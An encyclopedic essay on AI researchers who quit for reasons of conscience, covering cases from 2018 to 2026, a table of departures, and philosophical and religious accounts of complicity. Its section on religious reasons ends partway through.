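# Engineers who leave AI work on moral or religious grounds: motives, costs and how they are judged

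## What counts as leaving AI work for reasons of conscience

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) quit because they have come to think the work is wrong. A few object on religious grounds, but most have secular reasons, such as the use of AI in war or the chance that humans lose control of it. These resignations drew wide attention in 2018, when about a dozen Google employees left over Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Resignations became much more frequent in 2026, which brought debate about whether people with such doubts should leave, stay and object, or refuse only some of the work. People also disagree about whether leaving changes anything and how far to believe the reasons that leavers give.

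Most of the cases come from AI labs, which are companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable AI models. The most relevant here are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, a London-based division of Google. Their technical staff do two broad kinds of work. Capabilities work makes the models more powerful. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, did pretraining research, according to the resignation statement that Revkin reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, and research on it is a pure form of capabilities work. Safety research tries to keep models under control and prevent them from doing harm. The two kinds of work overlap in practice, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably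 also makes it a better product.

Many lab employees do neither. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, worked on reducing electricity waste in the grid. She now calls that work "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026).

### Telling conscience from the ordinary job market

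Leaving a job for reasons of conscience means leaving mainly because one judges the work, or what the employer does with it, to be morally or religiously wrong. The definition mentions the employer so that it covers Liguori, whose work on efficient power grids was not objectionable in itself. Most people who fall outside the definition do so because such a judgment was not their main reason for leaving.

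AI researchers often change jobs, usually for reasons that need no moral explanation. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that in 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, left DeepMind for OpenAI, and two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. Neither move counts as leaving for reasons of conscience, though moral judgement may have played some part. Axios says top researchers weigh whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly, along with money, computing power and the company's prospects of leading the field. A researcher who changes labs for all of these reasons at once has made a career decision that is partly ethical, which is not enough to make it a departure of conscience.

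Burnout is also a separate reason for leaving. Hieu Pham, who left OpenAI in February 2026, cited his health, and there is no reason to think he left in protest. But some people leave for both reasons. Liguori told Breese that Google disgusted her and that the mental strain of fighting it from inside had grown too great. When the strain comes from the moral conflict, it seems fair to count the conflict as the main reason.

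Only people who state a moral or religious objection count as leaving for reasons of conscience. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left Google after 27 years to found a start-up with three colleagues. Outsiders took the news as a sign that Google was falling behind its rivals, as Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports. Other events could suggest a moral motive. Several Google employees had resigned over a Pentagon contract that April, and Dean had earlier signed a court brief supporting Anthropic during its own dispute with the Pentagon, as Turner recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. But Dean gave no such motive, so his departure is not counted here.

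The person must also have chosen to leave, which is sometimes disputed. In December 2020, Google announced that it had accepted the resignation of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Gebru said Google had fired her.

Finally, some people leave technology jobs over AI, or over their employer's military ties, without having built AI themselves. René Mayrhofer, who left Google in June 2026, worked on the security of Android phones. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* describes his objections, which are similar to Liguori's. These related cases show how far the sentiment spreads, but the person leaving is less directly involved in what troubles them.

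### What people object to

Military use and surveillance account for the largest recent group of departures over conscience at Google. The April 2026 contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI in classified work for any lawful government purpose. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC reporting, the contract also rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" (in translation). But Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who left in October, told the BBC that Google appeared to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon did with its models. Alex Turner, a safety researcher there, resigned because he thought the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, as Kanchwala reported in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026). Liguori also objected to Google's contracts with the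 Israeli state.

A second group objects to the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. They worry mainly about labs using AI models to build smarter models, which then build smarter ones again. Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Josh Engels, formerly of DeepMind's safety team, argued that nobody yet knows how to make systems reliable enough for this to be safe, and that his colleague Bilal Chughtai left at around the same time with similar fears. People can hold this view without thinking disaster is certain. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on DeepMind's chips and cited his Christian faith when he resigned, considers the risk real but uncertain and finds that uncertainty alarming, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story.

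*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Liguori, who left over what her employer does now, with others who left over what AI might do someday. The distinction is useful because a signed contract and a future catastrophe involve different kinds of evidence. But it sorts objections more neatly than people, who can have more than one. Kirsch also doubted that Google could develop superintelligence safely, and Liguori's farewell letter condemned the race to release AI agents, regardless of the customer.

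Others who left were worried about harm to users. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, a product people confide in. Some have objected to the use of creators' work. Ed Newton-Rex quit Stability AI, which makes image and music generators, in 2023 because the company defended training its models on copyrighted work without permission. Suchir Balaji came to a similar view of OpenAI.

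Objections to AI itself are rarer because people who hold them seldom take jobs at AI labs. Chad Whitacre, an open-source programmer, withdrew from technology altogether in May 2026. In a typewritten letter that Willison (2026) posted, he called AI "the last straw" and wrote admiringly of the Amish.

Several well-known resignations fit none of these headings. They concern how a lab conducts itself, including its priorities, what it publishes and whom it answers to. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, reportedly complained that the company had grown reluctant to publish research critical of AI. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself as much as in the organisation. The news site American Bazaar reported both.

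### Ways of leaving, and of refusing without leaving

Some people who leave for reasons of conscience resign without telling anyone outside the company why. Others issue a public warning or accusation when they leave. Coxon went further and left the whole industry, as AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes. He had earlier moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Moving to another lab can also be a departure of conscience if the person objects to one employer's conduct. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 after a long disagreement over its priorities and now leads safety research at Anthropic. Engels went to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

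Some people refuse tasks but keep their jobs. The clearest examples so far come from jobs that involve using AI rather than building it. In June 2026, a software engineer who belongs to the Unitarian Universalist church won an exemption from using AI, according to Jezebel's *Woman Successfully Nabs Religious Exemption from Using AI at Work* (2026). David Durman, a humanist and an administrator at the University of Kentucky, won one that autumn, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Man Granted Religious Exemption Against Using AI at Work* (2026). Lawyers call this a religious accommodation, in which the employer changes the job so that a worker need not act against a sincere religious belief.

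One person can pass through several of these forms. Liguori first wrote to her teammates and signed a petition with more than 600 colleagues. When Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway, she stopped working, using up sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned about six months later.

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who thinks an organisation is going wrong can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or complain from inside, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, holds people back from leaving and so gives them time to complain. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave. But where leaving is easy, the members who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained loudest. Hirschman also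 saw that someone who quits an organisation whose output affects everybody, unlike a shopper who changes brands, must still live with that output, and so has a reason to resign in protest and keep fighting from outside. The same applies to a researcher who thinks a lab may build something dangerous to all of humanity.

### Pay in shares

Money affects when people leave and how others judge their departure. AI labs pay technical staff partly in equity, meaning company shares or rights to them. This equity vests, or becomes the employee's property, in portions over time. A common American schedule runs for four years, with nothing vesting in the first year.

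An engineer granted 4,800 shares on those terms gets none of them if they leave after eleven months. After twelve months 1,200 shares vest at once, and then another 100 each month, so an engineer who leaves after thirty months keeps 3,000 and forfeits 1,800. If the company is private, the engineer usually can't sell the shares until it arranges a sale or lists them publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list in 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

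A researcher who resigns a week before a large block of equity vests gives it up, while one who resigns a week after keeps it. Resigning after the vesting date weakens any claim that the resignation was a sacrifice, but it doesn't prove bad faith, since a person may have sound reasons to wait a few days for pay they have mostly earned.

### The main departures since 2018

Where the exact date of leaving is uncertain, the table gives the nearest period.

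| Date | Name | Employer | Role | Stated objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | About a dozen employees | Google | Various | Analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon |
| Aug 2018 | Jack Poulson | Google | Research scientist | Plan for a censored search engine in China |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Vice-president and researcher | Dangers of AI; wanted to speak freely about them |
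| Nov 2023 | Ed Newton-Rex | Stability AI | Vice-president for audio | Training on copyrighted work without consent |
| Apr 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance researcher | No confidence that the lab would handle human-level AI responsibly |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Co-head of a safety team | The lab's core priorities |
| May 2024 | Gretchen Krueger | OpenAI | Policy researcher | Weak accountability and transparency |
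| Aug 2024 | Suchir Balaji | OpenAI | Researcher | Training on copyrighted work |
| Sept 2025 | Tom Cunningham | OpenAI | Economic researcher | Reluctance to publish research critical of AI |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Head of safeguards research | Pressure to set values aside |
| Feb 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Mar 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI | Head of robotics hardware | Pentagon deal; surveillance and autonomous weapons |
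| Mid-2026 | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Safety researcher | Pentagon deal without firm safeguards |
| Summer 2026 | Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | Safety researcher | Capabilities outpacing safety |
| Aug 2026 | Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | Safety researcher | Unsafe self-improvement of AI |
| 8 Sept 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Pretraining researcher | Race to superintelligence |
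| Sept 2026 | Robert O'Callahan | Google DeepMind | Chip engineer | Pace of AI; Christian faith |
| Oct 2026 | Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind | Researcher | Weak oversight of military AI |
| 20 Oct 2026 | Sofia Liguori | Google DeepMind | Research engineer | Military contracts with the US and Israel |

Hinton and Engels fit the definition least well. Hinton mainly wanted to speak freely, and Engels had enjoyed his job at DeepMind but thought the stakes were a reason to take a different one.

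### What the record leaves out

Nobody counts these departures. The labs do not publish the reasons people give for leaving, so a case becomes public only when the person who left, or a reporter, discloses it. The BBC found several DeepMind workers who had resigned over military contracts or were about to, as relayed in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), but few of them are named anywhere. Contracts can also discourage people from speaking. Google's staff in Britain had signed a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company even after they left. Breese reports that an executive told them Google would not enforce it, but only after Liguori had broken it.

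This makes it risky to draw conclusions from the counts. Ten of the eighteen named people in the table left in 2026. That may reflect a rise in objections, larger workforces, or reporters looking for such cases after Coxon's statement reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Probably all three contributed. No one can calculate a rate without knowing how many people left the labs in total, or how many shared the objections and stayed. Seven of the eighteen were safety or policy researchers, and the same caution applies to that number. People who worry about AI may go into such jobs and later leave them, but the press also pays more attention when a safety researcher quits.

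Stated reasons can be incomplete, because a resignation letter is public and its writer has every incentive to put the noblest motive first and leave out a quarrel with a manager or a better offer. Even a sincere letter may not explain why someone left when they did. In November 2025 O'Callahan wrote in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* that he worked for DeepMind and believed both that AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity and that Jesus rose from the dead, but he stayed for another ten months.

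## The view that one must not take part in wrongful work

O'Callahan spent ten months working in a field that he expected to end in disaster. On the strictest view, someone in his position who judges the work seriously wrong must give it up, even if the employer fills the post within a week and nothing else changes. Most people already think this way about crime, and wouldn't excuse a getaway driver on the grounds that the gang knew other drivers.

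This view can seem to give more weight to the engineer's conduct than to the people the work may hurt. The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of why a person's own part in a wrong matters apart from its effects. Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin later worked out how to tell a large part in a wrong from a small one.

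### George the chemist

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. Poor health limits the jobs he can take. His wife works to support the family, which puts them under great strain, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such warfare.

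The older man replies that he isn't too keen on the research himself, but the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older man wants George to have the job partly because this rival's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

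Williams built the case so that the consequences all favour taking the job. The family gets an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much well-being they produce, must therefore say that George should obviously accept. Williams traced this to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which holds that if only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. If George refused the job, he would be as responsible for his rival's extra progress as if he had made it himself.

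One might try to rescue the refusal by adding more consequences. George would feel terrible in the job, for instance. Williams thought this no help, because by the utilitarian's own reckoning George would be doing the right thing, so his guilt would be irrational and should count for little or nothing. Nor would his refusal set an example, since he holds no public position. (A well-known AI researcher might set one, but then the refusal would depend on its audience, and Williams was after a reason that George would have with no audience at all.)

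Williams's reason was integrity. People build their lives around commitments, such as a cause, a person or a career, and their actions flow from these. A utilitarian treats George's opposition to chemical weapons as one satisfaction among many, and thinks he should give it up when the others outweigh it. But they outweigh it largely because of what the rival and whoever runs the laboratory want. George would have to spend his working life acting against a deep conviction because somebody else lacks it. Williams called such a demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity", because it separates a man from the convictions that his actions come from.

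Williams thought integrity could be outweighed. He paired George's case with that of Jim, a botanist who arrives by accident in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one captive himself, the captain will free the others. Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong about George but probably right, though not obviously, that Jim should shoot. He wondered how much it mattered that the people at risk in Jim's case were real and present rather than hypothetical, in the future or far away.

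AI work only partly resembles either case. An engineer who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone thinks far more than twenty lives are at stake, but the victims are at least as hypothetical as George's. Unlike George, the engineer has usually already taken the job and done some of the work. Williams admitted that examples like his limit a person's choices and hide how the person got into the situation. Most AI researchers have many more choices than George, who is unwell and out of work, so they have less excuse for staying in work they think is wrong.

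Williams's argument from integrity also doesn't establish that the work is wrong. A researcher who has devoted her life to building superintelligence because she expects it to cure diseases would be just as alienated from her convictions if someone used a calculation of the consequences to argue her out of it. The argument protects anyone who acts from deep commitment, so the case for leaving still depends on the engineer having judged the work correctly.

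### Grading complicity

George would have worked on the weapons research itself. Most people at an AI company are less directly involved in whatever they object to, and it is not obvious how indirect their involvement must be before it no longer counts as taking part.

Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that complicity means contributing causally to a wrong that somebody else commits. In *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), they explain that people who commit a wrong jointly are worse than complicit, since each bears full responsibility for it. People whose conduct has no causal bearing on the wrong are not complicit in it, even if they associate with those who commit it.

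How much blame an accomplice deserves then depends on four factors:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- how responsible the accomplice is for the contribution, which requires acting voluntarily and knowing, or being in a position where one should have known, both that the act contributes and that the thing it contributes to is wrong;
- how much the act contributes;
- how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

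The communication scholar Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the relation out as an equation:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility appears in both terms, so a person who bears none is not to blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it.

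Contribution takes the most work to assess. Lepora and Goodin consider all the ways the wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and calculate the share in which the person's act would be necessary. They call this share centrality. They also consider how many further choices and chance events lie between the act and the wrong, whether the act's effects can be reversed, and whether the person helped to make the plan or only followed it.

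Suppose an AI company sells its best model to an army, which uses it to choose targets unlawfully. Ruth helps train the model. Colin maintains the company's payroll and room-booking software. Both know about the contract.

| Factor | Ruth, who trains the model | Colin, who maintains office software |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Unlawful killing | The same |
| Responsibility | Full: she chose the job and knows where the model goes | Nearly full, though he may never have connected payroll with bombing |
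| Centrality | Necessary in perhaps one case in five | Almost nil, since any payroll system would do |
| Distance from the wrong | Others must adapt the model, sell it and act on its output | Further still |
| Reversibility | Low once the army has the model | High |
| Role in the plan | Follows it | Follows it |
| Shared purpose | None, if she dislikes the contract | None, unless he approves of it |

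If badness is 10 and responsibility is 1 for both engineers, and centrality stands in for the whole of contribution, Ruth's centrality of 0.2 gives her a blame of 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 2. Colin's blame is 0.01 if his centrality is 0.001. But if he is delighted that the army is killing these people and scores 1 for shared purpose, his total rises to 1.01, about half of Ruth's, even though he still only maintains the payroll system. The scale is arbitrary, and nobody should rank real colleagues this way, but the result fits the ordinary reaction that a payroll engineer who cheers the bombing is worse than one who is appalled by it.

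The older chemist's argument that someone else would do the job lowers Ruth's score but needn't bring it to zero. Lepora and Goodin give the example of a firing squad whose four marksmen hit the victim's heart at the same instant. No single shot changed the outcome, but any one of them would have if the other three guns had jammed, and Lepora and Goodin think this possibility is enough to make each shot a contribution. How often Ruth's work would make a difference depends on how replaceable AI researchers are, which is a question of fact.

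Lepora and Goodin differ from Williams here. On their account, if the company could replace Ruth in every realistic scenario, she would contribute nothing and so would not be complicit. Williams's argument would still give her a reason to refuse, because it concerns what she spends her life doing. An engineer who says "I won't be part of this" may mean that the work would make them complicit or that they don't want to spend their life doing it, and evidence that they are replaceable is a good answer only to the first objection.

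Liguori's work on the electricity grid would be about as central to the wrongdoing as Colin's. Her remark about the devil's nice face suggests another way of contributing, by making the company look better than it is. Reagle notes that merely associating with wrongdoers becomes complicity when it encourages them. It is hard to know whether one engineer's good works ever encouraged Google to sign a military contract, so the case that Liguori was complicit is weaker than the case that Ruth was.

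Even a high score does not mean that Ruth must leave. Lepora and Goodin wrote about humanitarian aid, where supplying a warlord may be the only way to keep other people from starving. They accept that such complicity can be the lesser evil, but insist that it is still an evil, even when well intended. So Ruth may have good reason to stay, but she can't claim that she is doing nothing wrong. Religious teaching on taking part in wrongdoing draws some of the same distinctions as Lepora and Goodin.

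### Refusals in weapons research, 1944 to 1985

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first. He recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, that in March 1944 he heard the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then allies, and thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home to Britain.

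The security officers answered Rotblat with a thick dossier accusing him of being a Soviet spy. He refuted it easily by showing that the dates of conversations it described were wrong. The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. The box containing his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York, and he sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

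Rotblat's departure is one of the purest recorded cases of non-participation. He could not warn the public or even his colleagues, he had no prospect of stopping the project, and anyone who relied on the official story would not have known that he left for reasons of conscience. John Holdren, later President Obama's science adviser, called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail (Holdren, in *Retrospective*).

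Rotblat's objection was also narrower than a pacifist's. He had been willing to build the bomb to deter a German one, and wrote forty years later that he couldn't be sure he would act differently in the same situation. In 1944 the purpose changed, and he found that he no longer shared it, in Lepora and Goodin's terms. Some people have joined AI labs for a similar reason, that careful people should get to superintelligence before careless ones. That reason also stops applying if the careless rival drops out or the employer turns out to want something else.

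After the Second World War, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener, a leading mathematician, for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government. Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information is not always innocent. The scientists who built the bomb, he argued, had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust with it, and he did not intend to help bomb or poison defenceless peoples.

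Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop anyone from getting the paper, and he told his correspondent to ask the government, which owned it. He could "only protest pro forma", but he was glad of the chance to raise the issue, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in an American Trotskyist newspaper, wrote that Wiener had acted honourably but that his position was of limited use, and that critics with lower moral standards and better logic had already got the better of him.

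Wiener's principle has held up better than his factual judgement. He wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would give people at home no protection. Armed forces later used them to shoot down bombers and other missiles. This mistake doesn't make his refusal dishonourable, but a person who refuses to take part in something should be right about what it is.

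David Parnas, a leading software engineer, had an objection that others could check. He had consulted for the US Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had nothing against weapons work in general. In 1985 he joined a panel advising on the computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The panel's ten members received $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. He resigned on 28 June, within weeks of being invited, and sent eight short essays with his letter.

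In the essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argues that nobody could ever trust the missile shield's software. Engineers can describe a bridge or an amplifier with continuous mathematics, in which a small change in input makes a small change in output. But software has an enormous number of separate states, and one wrong step can have any effect, so programmers rely on long testing under realistic conditions and on repairs in the field. The shield's software would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle, while running on whatever part of the network the attacker had left working. The only realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would end before anyone could fix a bug.

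This becomes a moral argument only when one considers the panel's purpose. Parnas thought the public was being given a false promise, and he refused to take part in what Peace Magazine called a fraud in its introduction to the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987). He later wrote a chapter about the episode, titled *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988). He also rejected the suggestion that the money would at least produce good research, arguing in the last of the eight essays that military funding of computer science was inefficient.

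Other scientists told the Los Angeles Times that he had been hasty, since the panel existed to explore such problems. Charles Seitz, a computer scientist who stayed on it, was not convinced either way about whether the system was feasible. Outsiders could follow this disagreement whatever their views on war. Engels's worry that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliable enough to improve itself safely is also partly moral and partly technical. Such an objection can persuade people who have no moral quarrel with the work, but it loses its force if somebody solves the technical problem.

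### O'Sullivan and Mayrhofer

Staff protests led Google to give up Project Maven (Nolan, 2026), but other companies worked on it too, including Clarifai, a New York firm that makes image-recognition software. Clarifai was developing tools for Maven that detect objects in aerial photographs. Liz O'Sullivan, who had joined the company in 2017, realised after talking to friends and colleagues that the same technology could end up in autonomous weapons (Associated Press, 2019).

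In January 2019 O'Sullivan wrote to the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, on behalf of a group of employees. She asked whether the technology would go into weapons, and asked him to sign a pledge never to contribute to weapons that can find and kill people without a human decision. She had signed it herself, along with thousands of AI researchers. Zeiler called a company-wide meeting and said he was willing to sell such technology to the government. O'Sullivan left the next day. "I could not abide being part of that, so I quit," she wrote in an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company’s Work* (2019). Zeiler has said that the Maven work fitted the company's mission of speeding up human progress.

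O'Sullivan's case fits Williams's argument unusually well because her commitment existed in writing before the conflict arose. Before the meeting, she could say that she didn't know where the technology would go, which might have been a defence under Lepora and Goodin's scheme. Zeiler's answer removed that defence, because if she had stayed after it she would have contributed knowingly.

René Mayrhofer's resignation from Google is harder to assess because his own work was far from what he objected to. He became director of Android platform security in 2017, while also a tenured professor in Linz, Austria, and worked on protections such as encrypting even the cheapest Android phones. In Mayrhofer (2026), *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell*, the public version of a farewell note to colleagues, he recalled a company where employees could argue with the founders every week. He had signed the 2018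 letter against Project Maven, and he quoted the principles Google published that year, which ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped those restrictions in February 2025.

In 2026 he complained that management had quietly abandoned its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because AI models use so much energy, that it was now signing deals with the US military, and that it did all this without any debate inside the company. He regarded the contract's phrase "any lawful purpose" as worthless because, in his view, the US government had repeatedly broken international law while claiming to act lawfully. Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) quotes at length the note in which he called himself a pacifist who had decided long ago not to work for armed forces engaged in offensive war. He thought strictly defensive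 action was a more complicated matter.

Mayrhofer also had a personal reason. As an Austrian, he feared that the Pentagon might use Google's AI for mass surveillance of Europeans, "directly against me and mine". The contract's ban on mass surveillance covers only domestic surveillance, so it does not address his fear.

The note is dated 18 May, about three weeks after Google announced the deal. Mayrhofer's notice ran until 31 August, and he spent it handing over his projects, eWeek reported. But he wrote that he would "immediately disconnect" from any AI work that might fall under the Pentagon agreement. Whether or not he knew of Lepora and Goodin's grading, his actions fit it, because he stopped the work closest to the wrong at once and wound down the more distant work in an orderly way.

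Their scheme gives him less reason to have left altogether. Encrypting phones adds very little to the Pentagon's classified work, and nothing obvious to Google's electricity use. Judged by consequences, he should probably have stayed, since his team protected billions of people. He told Business Insider that the decision was hard because he was weighing the good he could still do in Android security against tolerating the military side. He left because he would not personally align himself with the company's direction. Williams defends this kind of reason, and its strength depends on his argument.

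Mayrhofer did not blame the members of his team who stayed. He said that as a tenured academic he did not depend on Google's pay, and that many others were not so lucky. This is consistent with thinking the work wrong for everybody, because a person with no other income chooses less freely and so is less responsible, and people may differ in which commitments are central to their lives. Kirsch, who told Business Insider in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, stayed at DeepMind until October.

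Some people outside the labs have left because AI had entered their own work, including Whitacre, the open-source programmer who gave up technology in May 2026. Bron Eager, an academic who worked in AI training, resigned after a growing feeling that something wasn't right. The decision was less sudden than people tend to imagine, and Eager (2026) wrote that "the moment had been building for years." The idea of complicity does not fit these cases, because there may be no contract to refuse and no single wrongdoer to stop helping. Williams's account fits them better, because people can lose touch with the convictions behind their work even if no one asks them to build a weapon.

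### At whose expense?

The standard objection to all of these people is that they avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer the consequences. George follows his conscience, but his children go on suffering and his rival speeds up work on the weapons. Williams considered the charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness", mostly in connection with Jim, and admitted that it was powerful.

Williams replied that anyone who calls George squeamish is assuming what they need to prove. They are treating his reluctance as an unpleasant sensation, like nausea, that a decent person would put up with for the sake of others. But George is reluctant because he thinks the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't help settle whether he is right. The charge is unnecessary for someone who already accepts the utilitarian count, and anyone who rejects that count has no reason to accept this description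 of their feelings.

This answers the charge of squeamishness, but people harmed by a refusal can still object on other grounds. If Jim refuses to shoot, the relatives of the dead can tell him that he could have prevented the deaths, and Williams agreed that this would be true. It therefore matters a good deal whether a particular engineer's departure leaves anyone worse off.

The objection that engineers who leave abandon people they could have protected often doesn't apply. Rotblat was building the bomb, and nobody was counting on him to restrain it. The same is true of most people who leave capabilities work. The objection is more serious for those whose job was to protect others, such as Mayrhofer or a safety researcher at a lab. Even then, if a colleague will take over the harmful work, so that leaving achieves nothing, a colleague can presumably take over the protective work too, so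 that leaving does little harm. Mayrhofer said that very good people remained on his team. The objection is strongest when the replacement would be worse, which is why Williams gave George a zealous rival. Anyone who raises it against a real engineer needs some evidence about who would get the job.

Leaving also can't undo work already done, and people can miss this when they speak of "clean hands". The government had Wiener's paper on file regardless of what he told the aircraft company, and a researcher who quits a lab leaves behind the methods that went into its last model. Rotblat seems to have felt this limit. He moved into medical physics so that he could decide how his work was applied, and he spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, the series of scientists' conferences he had helped to found.

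A better reply to the objection is to ask what would happen if everyone with scruples followed the older chemist's advice. He dislikes chemical weapons and tries to fill the post with someone who dislikes them too. If all such people took these posts, the laboratory would be staffed by able people with private doubts, each slowing the research a little while still doing it. Rotblat remembered something similar at Los Alamos. Many of his colleagues had joined mainly because of the German bomb, and when that reason disappeared they found other reasons to stay and finish the work. Some wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. But this argument supports many people refusing together. It helps George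 less, because if he refuses alone, his rival still gets the job.

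## Religious reasons for leaving, and for staying

People faced George's problem long before Williams described it. For centuries servants, innkeepers and arms dealers asked priests and rabbis whether they could keep a job that helped somebody else do wrong, and no doubt many added that the wrongdoer could easily replace them. The answers grew into detailed tests of when helping with a wrong means sharing in it. These tests forbid less than outsiders tend to assume, and a believer who applied them carefully to a job at an AI lab might well decide to stay.

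### Cooperation with evil in Catholic teaching

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned sixty-five propositions that he thought were too lenient toward sinners. One concerned a servant who knowingly helps his master climb through a window to violate a young woman, by lending him a shoulder or carrying the ladder. Some moralists had argued that the servant commits no mortal sin if he does this for fear of serious harm, which they took to include angry looks from his master and dismissal. After the Pope's ruling, a servant could no longer excuse himself on those grounds, but it was still unclear what would excuse him.

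Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian bishop and saint, drew the distinction Catholics still use between formal and material cooperation in wrongdoing. Formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad intention, is always a sin. Material cooperation, in which the helper contributes to the act without wanting it, may be permissible. Pope John Paul II taught in *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), which is mainly about abortion and euthanasia, that some acts are formal cooperation by their very nature, even if the helper claims to disapprove. He acknowledged that people who refuse to cooperate might have to give up prestigious jobs or hopes of promotion.

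Most employees who dislike what their employer does cooperate at most materially, so it matters how closely they are involved. A servant who holds the woman down takes part in the crime itself, which moralists call immediate cooperation and almost never allow. The servant who holds the ladder cooperates proximately, and the carpenter who made it cooperates remotely, even if he suspected how it would be used. Helpers need a stronger reason when the wrong is worse, when they are closer to it, and when it would be harder to commit without them. They must also avoid scandal, which in theology means leading others into wrongdoing by example.

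Catholic doctrine on cooperation with wrongdoing often permits remote involvement. In December 2020 the Vatican's doctrinal office told Catholics that, if they had no alternative, they could take Covid-19 vaccines whose makers had used cell lines derived from foetuses aborted decades earlier. It reasoned that the patient's connection with those abortions was remote and that the pandemic was a serious reason to accept the vaccine.

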